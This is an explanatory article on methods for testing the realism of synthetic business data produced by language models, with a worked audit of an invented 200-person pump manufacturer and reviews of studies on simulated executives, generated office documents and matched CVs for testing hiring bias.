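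Era's internal databases can also be tested without outside figures. A program shuffles each column separately, which preserves its values but destroys any link between columns. A classifier then tries to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it fails, the columns are unrelated, which is a fault if they were meant to be linked.

Applied to the payroll firm from earlier, this test would flag firm B, where sex and job are unrelated, but not firm A, where every developer is a man and every administrator a woman. Firm A would be easier to tell from its shuffled copy than the accurate workforce would be from its own, because stronger links make the difference easier to detect, whether or not those links are realistic.

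Another generator also made most of its mistakes in the links between columns. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model turns business events into programs that create a company's records. Rule-based checks found almost no errors in seven invented businesses, but Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, found that 12.7% of the specified dependencies between columns or rows were wrong, for instance because a program had drawn related values independently.

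The error rate for the same invented coffee business rose from 3% with 10 operational tables to 7% with 100 and 17% with 1,000. A different model built the largest version, so size may not be the only cause of the increase. These checks also compare the data with its specification, which could be unrealistic.

### Asking people whether documents look real

*Using Large Language Models to Generate Authentic Multi-agent Knowledge Work Datasets* (Heim, Jilek and colleagues, 2024) compared generated office documents with genuine ones. Its program, KnoWoGen, simulates office workers and has a language model write their documents. The test used 25 documents (emails and meeting minutes) of five kinds, such as meeting invitations and progress discussions. For each kind, one document was real and Llama-13B-Chat, a small open model, wrote the other four. The real emails came from the Enron collection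 and the real minutes from a research dataset called ELITR.

The 29 participants, mostly researchers, students and software engineers, rated how realistic each document seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't know how many of the documents were real. Ratings of 5 or more, counted as "realistic", made up 53% of the ratings for generated documents and 74% of those for real documents.

| Rating | Generated | Real |
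|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (unrealistic) | 38% | 15% |
| 4 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 15% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 28% |
| 7 (most realistic) | 20% | 31% |

The average rating was about 4.4 for generated documents and 5.4 for real ones. If someone picked one rating of each kind at random, the real document would have the higher rating about 55% of the time and the generated one about 28%. The raters could tell the two apart somewhat, but were often wrong.

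With only five real documents, one odd email could shift the 74% considerably. The model is also old, and current ones would probably write more convincing emails. Raters most often complained about missing detail, generic content, implausible names and phone numbers, and repeated wording. Several of these faults resemble those in generated biographies.

Human ratings can also be high for the wrong reasons. Participants took spelling mistakes as a sign of authenticity, and Heim and colleagues suggest asking the model to include a few, which might raise the ratings without making the content more accurate. Each participant also judged one document at a time, which makes it hard to notice when an invented company's emails all resemble one another. The researchers leave that problem to later work.

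In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to judge whole databases. The benchmark contains two invented companies in Salesforce, one selling to businesses (29,101 records) and one selling to consumers (54,569 records). The professionals, who had experience of such systems, each explored one company, completed five tasks and rated its realism. Of the first company's raters, 66.7% called it realistic or highly realistic, compared with 62.3% for the second.

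Using the system for real tasks is a better test than reading isolated documents, but the study had no real company for comparison. The invented databases got about 70%, which would make them excellent if a real one got the same, but obviously faulty if a real one got 95%. The researchers inspected the data by hand for demographic bias and found none, but they give no counts by group, which would reveal a skew that a reader can easily miss.

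*ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for software that extracts information from documents, tested realism by direct comparison. Six non-expert volunteers saw pairs of pages, one from a real customer's document and one from the benchmark, and had to pick the real one or abstain. They picked correctly in 37.9% of cases, compared with 23.8% for pages from an earlier version of the benchmark. The paper treats a rate well below 50%, the rate for a coin toss, as a sign of reasonable realism.

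That standard is too lenient because the volunteers could abstain. Suppose they abstained on 50 of 100 pairs and picked the real page in 38 of the other 50. The detection rate would be 38%, but they would have been right in 76% of the pairs where they made a choice. Without the number of abstentions, readers can't tell from the detection rate how realistic the pages are.

### Playing the finance chiefs of real companies

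Researchers can also test whether a model can reproduce the views of a particular company's executives. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play chief financial officers (CFOs) who had answered a long-running American business survey. The study covers 6,075 answers from 1,218 public companies between 2002 and 2025. In the main question, CFOs rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100.

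Each prompt included a date and an instruction to ignore later events. It could also include a company profile and the person's earlier survey answers, and the model could sometimes search the web. The profile had up to 12 details, including the company's name, industry, revenue, number of employees and headquarters. To find out which information mattered, the researchers repeated 3,594 of the forecasts with different parts of the prompt removed.

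| Information in the prompt, besides the date | Variation in real answers explained |
|---|---|
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

In the first row, the model was not given the company's profile, including its name, but it did as well as when it had the profile. This suggests that nearly all of the 9.5% came from the date, since everyone's optimism rises and falls with the economy. Company details helped only when the model also had the person's earlier answers, and even then they added just 5 percentage points.

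The earlier answers also kept the simulated executives' responses varied. Within a given quarter, the spread of the model's answers was 90% of the real spread for people with a survey history, but only 26% for people answering for the first time. Invented finance chiefs have no survey history either, so a hundred of them would probably agree far more than a hundred real ones. Graham and colleagues also warn that forecasts for new companies may be unreliable.

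With the full prompt, the model's answers explained 27% of the variation in CFOs' optimism about the economy across the whole sample, 24% of the variation in optimism about their own companies and 7% of the variation in expected revenue growth. The model could follow the general mood better than the prospects of an individual business, and an invented company would have to get those prospects right.

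The study doesn't report accuracy by sector or company size. The fit was better when the profile had at least ten details (32%) than when it had fewer (21%), but the two groups may also differ in how many earlier answers the model received. Every company in the sample is publicly traded, so the study provides no evidence about small private businesses, which are the vast majority of firms.

### Comparing invented companies with a business register

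A more direct test would compare the sectors, sizes and countries of thousands of model-invented companies with official business registers. None of the builders of synthetic companies reports such a test, and perhaps nobody has run one. The question hardly arises in Era, because the user chooses the industry and size. It matters more when a model makes those choices or invents a company's customers and suppliers.

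For the United States, the reference could be the Census Bureau's Statistics of U.S. Businesses, which counts firms by industry and number of employees. Eurostat's structural business statistics do the same for the European Union. The two series need some adjustment to be comparable. American figures usually treat firms with 500 or more employees as large, while European ones use 250. Also, only the European series includes businesses without employees.

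The example below shows how the comparison would work. All its figures, including those for the register, are invented. A model has been asked 200 times to invent a company.

| Employees | Register, share of firms | Register, share of employees | Model's companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 10–49 | 16% | 20% | 35% |
| 50–249 | 3% | 15% | 45% |
| 250 or more | 1% | 50% | 15% |

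The total variation distance between the model's companies and those in the register is 0.75, half the sum of the absolute differences (0.75 + 0.19 + 0.42 + 0.14). The model produced far too many medium-sized companies and hardly any tiny ones. When its companies are compared with the share of employees in each size class instead, the distance is 0.45, and the main error is too few large companies.

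The right reference depends on the purpose. Someone testing accounting software on a typical set of businesses should use the share of firms. Someone who invents 200 employees and gives each a different employer should use the share of employees, because half of all workers in this example have a large employer.

A random sample of 200 firms would differ from the register by about 0.03 through chance alone, so an error of 0.75 would be unmistakable. A finer comparison needs many more companies. Four size bands, ten sectors and two regions make 80 combinations, so a sample of 200 has an average of 2.5 companies in each. If firms were spread evenly across the combinations, even a random sample of this size would differ from the register by about 0.26. With 10,000 companies, the difference would fall to about 0.04.

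The study would also need rules for assigning each invented company to an official sector, and those rules could affect the result, as they did when Bae sorted Korean job titles. It should use several prompts and models, because a model's defaults can change with the wording. It should also check company sizes within each sector, since a model could get both totals right and still invent restaurants with 2,000 employees and car factories with six.

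### Synthetic firms without a language model

Statisticians create realistic firms in a different way, by imitating the records of a real survey. In *Developing Synthetic Microdata Through Machine Learning for Firm-Level Business Surveys*, Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues (2025) are preparing a synthetic version of the US Annual Business Survey, whose individual records are confidential. The results for that survey are still restricted, so they demonstrated the method on a public file of 2.1 million firms from the 2007 Survey of Business Owners.

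Their programs use decision trees to generate a firm one attribute at a time. Each tree uses attributes such as sector and state to sort real firms into groups with similar values for the next attribute. A new firm follows the same branches and receives a value typical of the group it reaches. Because each value depends on earlier ones, the method can preserve relationships between attributes as well as totals.

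The researchers made two synthetic files with different software, each containing over a million firms and 54 attributes. They compared random combinations of attributes in each file with those in the original, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1,000 means a perfect match. Both files scored 992, against a baseline of 994. If the scale is linear, 992 corresponds to an average total variation distance of 0.008. Exporters made up 11.5% of the employer firms in the original file and 11.6% in both synthetic ones.

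A harder test was to repeat a published analysis of immigrant-owned firms. In the original file, immigrant ownership multiplied the odds of exporting by between 1.74 and 1.85 (95% confidence interval). In the two synthetic files, the intervals were 1.42 to 1.51 and 1.67 to 1.77. Both synthetic files reproduced the direction of the effect, but the first clearly understated it.

The method did worse with small groups. Businesses owned by Black women and by Hispanic women each made up 1.3% to 1.5% of firms in the original data but about 1% in the synthetic files. Repeating a study of firms that failed in their first year did not lead to the same conclusions. Cisneros and colleagues suggest that errors grow when an analysis combines several synthetic attributes or uses a small part of the file. Software that predicts which new businesses will fail would therefore need testing on other data.

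Builders can learn basic facts about real companies from these files, despite their objection that confidentiality rules this out. The files contain a firm's sector, state, revenue, payroll and details of its owners, but no emails, tickets or staff list. A builder could draw the basic facts from such a file and have a language model write the rest, much as Nemotron-Personas does with people. Companies built from the 2007 file would have a realistic mix of sectors and sizes, but for the economy of almost two decades ago.

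## How to check a generated workforce for a given use

No single check finds every fault in a generated workforce. The example below follows one audit, from start to finish, of an invented pump manufacturer with 200 employees. A language model wrote the staff list and biographies. The company's figures and the official tables that the tester compares them with are also invented. The tester corrects each fault before the next check, so later counts describe the corrected workforce.

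### State the use

A tester wants to know whether a program that allocates training places would favour men over women at a typical manufacturer. The program uses each person's job, age, hours and shift. The generated workforce therefore needs a realistic mix of jobs, ages, hours and shifts, and a realistic share of women in each job.

Writing this list shows, before any counting starts, that the model has put everyone on the day shift, although a real pump factory would run nights too. Comparisons of sex, age and job with official figures would not reveal this, because they don't cover shifts.

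Different uses require different checks. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) distinguish between matching individuals' answers, matching the distribution of answers and preserving relationships, such as differences between age groups. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a European survey about AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individuals' answers, but other models sometimes reproduced the spread of answers better. The researchers don't combine the results into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and the score could hide such trade-offs. The pump manufacturer's employees have no real counterparts, so only the distributions and relationships matter.

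To predict how employees would react to a new shift pattern, a tester would need to compare the generated workforce's responses with results from a real experiment. Checking that the workforce is realistic would not be enough. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that making simulated data more realistic did not make its estimates of experimental effects more accurate.

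### Choose and date the reference

The reference data should cover manufacturing workers and be from the same year as the invented company's records. The pump manufacturer's records are set in 2026, and the tester has two official tables of ages.

| Age | Generated staff | 2014 table, per 200 workers | 2025 table, per 200 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 35 to 54 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
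| 55 and over | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The staff matches the 2014 table exactly but has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the newer one. An auditor who had only the 2014 table would have approved a workforce with far too few older people, and no later step would have corrected the mistake.

Official figures can be uncertain too. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) recommends stating the population, weighting and precision of any human benchmark. If a labour survey reached only 50 clerks in manufacturing, for example, its estimate of the share of women among all such clerks could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

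### Code the jobs

Official tables count workers by occupation, so the tester assigns every job title to a standard classification instead of relying on the model's department labels. The labels look right, with 100 people in production, 40 in engineering, 40 in the office and 20 in management. But 15 of the production staff are "production planning coordinators", who schedule work and order materials. The classification counts them as clerks, so the factory has only 85 machine operators.

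Coders should not see names or sex when they code job titles. A coder who sees "Maria, production coordinator" may be more likely to choose a clerical code than one who sees "Marcus, production coordinator", which would create the pattern the audit is meant to detect. Titles that fit no code should also be counted, because discarding them could remove one kind of worker.

Some attributes appear only in the biographies. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a way to check these, in which a model writes a description of a person and an annotator extracts values such as education and income to compare with official surveys. The tester should check a sample of the extracted values by hand, since the annotator's errors would otherwise look like errors in the workforce.

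### Compare totals, then combinations

The tester replaces the 15 coordinators with machine operators and compares one attribute at a time. The share of women matches the reference, at 60 of 200, but only four employees work part time, while the reference implies 30. Someone reading the profiles would probably not notice, because there is nothing odd about any one person working full time.

A total can also look correct because two errors cancel out. Hou and Wang give the example of a population with two equal groups, where 30% of the first group and 70% of the second answer yes, for a total of 50%. A generated sample puts 70% of people in the first group, and 40% of the first group and 80% of the second answer yes, for a total of 52%. Correcting only the group sizes raises the total to 60%, which is further from the true figure.

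The next check covers combinations of attributes, here gender and job. The table compares the number of women in each job with the reference. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction.

| Job | Employees | Women, reference | Women, generated | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 100 | 20 | 12 | 2.5% |
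| Engineers | 40 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| Clerks | 40 | 28 | 38 | 0.01% |
| Managers | 20 | 6 | 3 | 11% |
| Whole company | 200 | 60 | 60 | |

The total variation distance for sex and job combined is 0.11, even though the totals for sex and for job each match exactly. Nearly all the clerks are women, and too few women work on the factory floor. In the test, a program that favoured operators over clerks would therefore appear to favour men more strongly than it would at a typical manufacturer.

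Models can make this kind of mistake even when a prompt supplies the right totals. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, three recent models generated patient records from summary statistics on hip-fracture patients. They reproduced many of the totals but missed correlations and other relationships that the prompt had not supplied. Researchers also check such relationships less often, as only five of the 27 studies in Hou and Wang's review examined how answers or attributes vary together, while 23 compared the distributions of single answers.

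### Allow for chance

If each of $n$ people in a job is a woman with probability $p$, the number of women will vary around $np$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The standard deviation for the 40 clerks is $\sqrt{40 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 2.9, so ten extra women is a difference of more than three standard deviations. For the 20 managers, the standard deviation is 2.0, and a random group would include three or fewer women about one time in nine. A tester who skipped this calculation would report a fault that might not exist.

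The tester can check the distance against chance in the same way. If the tester repeatedly drew a staff of 200 from the reference, keeping the number of people in each job fixed, the average distance would be about 0.045, and 95% of the draws would have a distance below roughly 0.08. The generated staff's distance of 0.11 is therefore too large to attribute to chance.

A difference that chance could explain does not prove a match. To test for a match, the tester can set a tolerance in advance, such as 10 percentage points, and require the confidence interval for the difference to fit inside it. Hou and Wang describe the usual version of this equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval. For three women among 20 managers, the interval for the share of women runs from about 6% to 32%. A 10-point tolerance around a reference share of 30% allows 20% to 40%. The interval lies only partly inside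 that range, so the result is inconclusive.

Generating more companies from the same prompt would settle the question. Twenty companies would have 400 managers, and based on the reference, we would expect 120 of them to be women, with a standard deviation of 9. If the model still averaged three women managers per company, the total would be only 60, clearly showing a bias.

Generating more companies would reveal the bias but not remove it. Hou and Wang calculate that if a model answers yes 50% of the time and the true figure is 45%, a standard 95% confidence interval from 100 generated answers includes the true figure 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the interval is narrower and includes it only 10.9% of the time, so a large generated sample can look very precise and still be wrong.

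Small samples of real people don't score perfectly either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) rates survey data on a scale where 1 is best, and its comparison sample of real people scored 0.825. A generated sample of similar size that scored 0.82 would have done about as well as the real one.

### Look for repetition, then read a sample

The tester now counts repeated first names. Official name statistics suggest that two randomly chosen workers have a 0.5% chance of sharing a first name. A staff of 200 has 19,900 possible pairs, so about 100 pairs should share one. The generated staff has 420 such pairs, and 276 of them come from 24 men called Marcus (24 × 23 ÷ 2). The tester also checks whether names repeat across companies generated by the same model.

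Finding near-duplicate biographies requires a measure of similarity. To compare sequences of actions by software agents, Wang and colleagues count the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, divide by the length of the longer one, and subtract the result from 1. The same method works for words. If two 60-word biographies differ by six substitutions, their similarity is 0.9. Among the pump manufacturer's 100 operators, 26 have a biography at least this similar to a colleague's. The earlier comparisons could not have found this problem, because the operators' sex, age and job are all correct.

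Reading the biographies reveals contradictions that nobody thought to count. Ten of the press operators have biographies that mention working from home two days a week, although nobody can run a factory press from home. Each biography words this differently, and all ten employees are plausible on every attribute in the table.

The number of biographies to read depends on how rare a fault the tester wants to find. If the fault affects 10 of the 200 people, a random sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 81% for a sample of 30.

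### Can a classifier tell generated records from real ones?

A classifier test can find faults that the tester didn't think to look for, but it needs real records. For the pump manufacturer, anonymised census records of manufacturing workers would do. The tester mixes equal numbers of real and generated records, trains a program to tell the two apart using some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

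Simple classifiers can miss broken links between attributes. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each attribute a number of points and adds them up. The generated staff has too many female clerks and too few female operators. Extra points for being a woman would help identify the surplus clerks, but would also wrongly mark the female operators as generated. Extra points for being a clerk would wrongly mark the male clerks. Because the totals for sex and for each job match the reference, these gains and losses cancel out. If the samples matched both sets of totals exactly, logistic regression would give every attribute zero points and be right half the time.

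A decision tree can split records by job and then by sex, so it can treat a female clerk differently from a female operator. Boosted trees combine many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Gruenbaum and colleagues cite research in which a linear classifier, a type that includes logistic regression, could hardly distinguish a table from a copy with each column shuffled separately. Boosted trees did not have this problem.

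Even an ideal classifier would find the pump manufacturer's staff difficult. With equal numbers of real and generated people, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}TV$$

where $TV$ is the total variation distance. For sex and job this gives 0.5 + 0.055, or 55.5%. With 400 test records the standard error is 2.5 points, so the result would be only about two standard errors above guessing. One company of 200 doesn't even supply that many test records, because some have to go into training. The test works better with records from many companies generated by the same prompt. With 2,000 test records, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

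High classifier accuracy doesn't by itself mean that the workforce is unsuitable. The classifier might have relied on a date format that the model always uses, which wouldn't affect the allocation of training places. Text is especially likely to be identifiable as generated. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* tested posts by nine openly released models on three social media platforms, and even the best could be told apart from human posts. A tester therefore needs to find out which clues the classifier used and whether they matter for the intended use.

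### SSDataBench and life histories

The pump manufacturer's audit compares people at one moment. If the program being tested also read career histories, the tester would have to check the order of events in people's lives, which models have handled especially badly.

The best evidence comes from SSDataBench, a benchmark published in May 2026. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues compared data from 15 models with seven social surveys on subjects such as income, marriage, health and attitudes. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time. The table lists the five kinds of statistical pattern the researchers tested, with an example of each for a workforce.

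| Pattern | Example for a workforce |
|---|---|
| Distribution of one attribute | Share of women |
| Association between two attributes | Share of women in each job |
| Prediction of an outcome from several attributes | Pay, given sex, job and education |
| Distribution of life-event sequences | How many people study, work and then return to study |
| Association between these sequences and other attributes | Whether women's careers have more breaks than men's |

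Hou and Wang report in their review that the models failed most clearly on the distribution of life-event sequences, where pass rates were close to zero. Xie and colleagues conclude more generally that the models reduce the variety among people to simplified types. A model that did this with CVs might give most engineers the same smooth progression from degree to senior post, with few career changes or years out of work.

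Xie and colleagues gave the models little information about each person, so more detailed prompts might produce better results. They also report preliminary evidence that training on social science data improves the results.

Hou and Wang warn that pass rates also depend on sample size, so a near-zero rate shows that the sequences are wrong, but not by how much.

### Tests for discrimination need matched CVs

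A test for hiring bias needs applicants who differ only in the protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity. In a representative workforce, men and women also differ in their jobs and experience, so those differences, rather than bias, could explain a gap in their scores.

Matching also makes small biases much easier to detect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program deducts 2 points from every woman and that applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points because their qualifications differ. With 100 unrelated men and 100 unrelated women, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the tester could easily mistake the penalty for chance. If the tester instead submits each of 100 CVs twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, the qualifications cancel out. If the gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 2 points,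 the standard error of the average gap is only 0.2 points.

*Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes a set of 1,730 CVs for fairness testing. The CVs cover six sectors and recombine material from 948 CVs donated by people in Europe. To protect the donors, the program that generated the set used a combination of traits only if at least 20 real CVs shared it. As a result, each synthetic CV represents only one trait, such as being a woman or being over 50, and none represents a woman over 50.

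The researchers compared the synthetic and donated CVs on single attributes but not on combinations of them. Sex matched almost perfectly. LGBTQ+ status matched worst, at 6% of the synthetic CVs that covered this attribute and about 17% of donors. A reviewer also removed unusual careers, such as a chief executive who later became an accounting assistant. The CVs looked convincing, since crowdworkers told real from synthetic only 53% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the mix of people was right.

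These CVs can show how a program ranks a fairly realistic pool of applicants. They are less suitable for proving discrimination, because the women's and men's CVs contain different qualifications.

For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built matched CVs by adding standard job titles and tasks from O*NET, the American occupational database, to career histories from an existing dataset. The 1,073 CVs covered 232 job titles. Each had eight versions that differed only in the applicant's name, chosen to suggest a man or woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The task descriptions came word for word from O*NET, so no language model could describe women's work differently from men's.

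Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of these CVs for specific job openings. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and average length and tone were almost the same for every group. But the sentence assessing the applicant's suitability sometimes changed considerably. When another model simulated hiring decisions, these changes helped and harmed applicants from all groups about equally, so comparing group averages could miss them.

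The average gap between men and women can be zero even when every woman's score depends on her name, for example if a program adds 5 points to half of the women's scores and deducts 5 from the other half. The tester should therefore also count how many matched CVs get a different decision when the name changes. Some decisions might change even if the name stayed the same, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice to measure this background variation.

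### Why one model shouldn't both write and score CVs

When a language model writes the CVs for a hiring test, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring them with a model from a different family, in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. A model may prefer text in its own style. If it wrote the men's CVs in a style closer to its usual one than the women's, it might score them higher for that reason, and the tester could not separate this preference from bias against women. The researchers did not measure how much difference using another model family makes.

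Someone testing a particular company's hiring program can't choose the scoring model, so they should change the writing model instead. Taking the content from a source such as O*NET avoids the problem altogether.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, also separate qualifications from identity. A model first writes a CV with no name, age or other personal details. It then adds a trait and must leave the qualifications unchanged. The researchers deliberately include some CVs that don't fit the job, so the test can also show whether a trait helps unqualified applicants.

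Their example departs from this design because all nine variants change at least two of the neutral CV's traits, and most change three or four. The neutral CV represents a young man who lives nearby, speaks only French and has no disability. One variant makes the applicant an older woman who lives farther away and also speaks English. If her score differed from his, nobody could tell which trait was responsible, and speaking English may be a genuine qualification.

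The researchers also check whether adding a trait has accidentally changed the qualifications, by measuring how much the CV's job-match score changes. But they use the same score to measure bias, so a large change could mean either that the model altered the applicant's experience or that the scoring program is biased. Comparing the employers, dates, duties and skills in each pair of CVs line by line instead would show whether the qualifications had changed.
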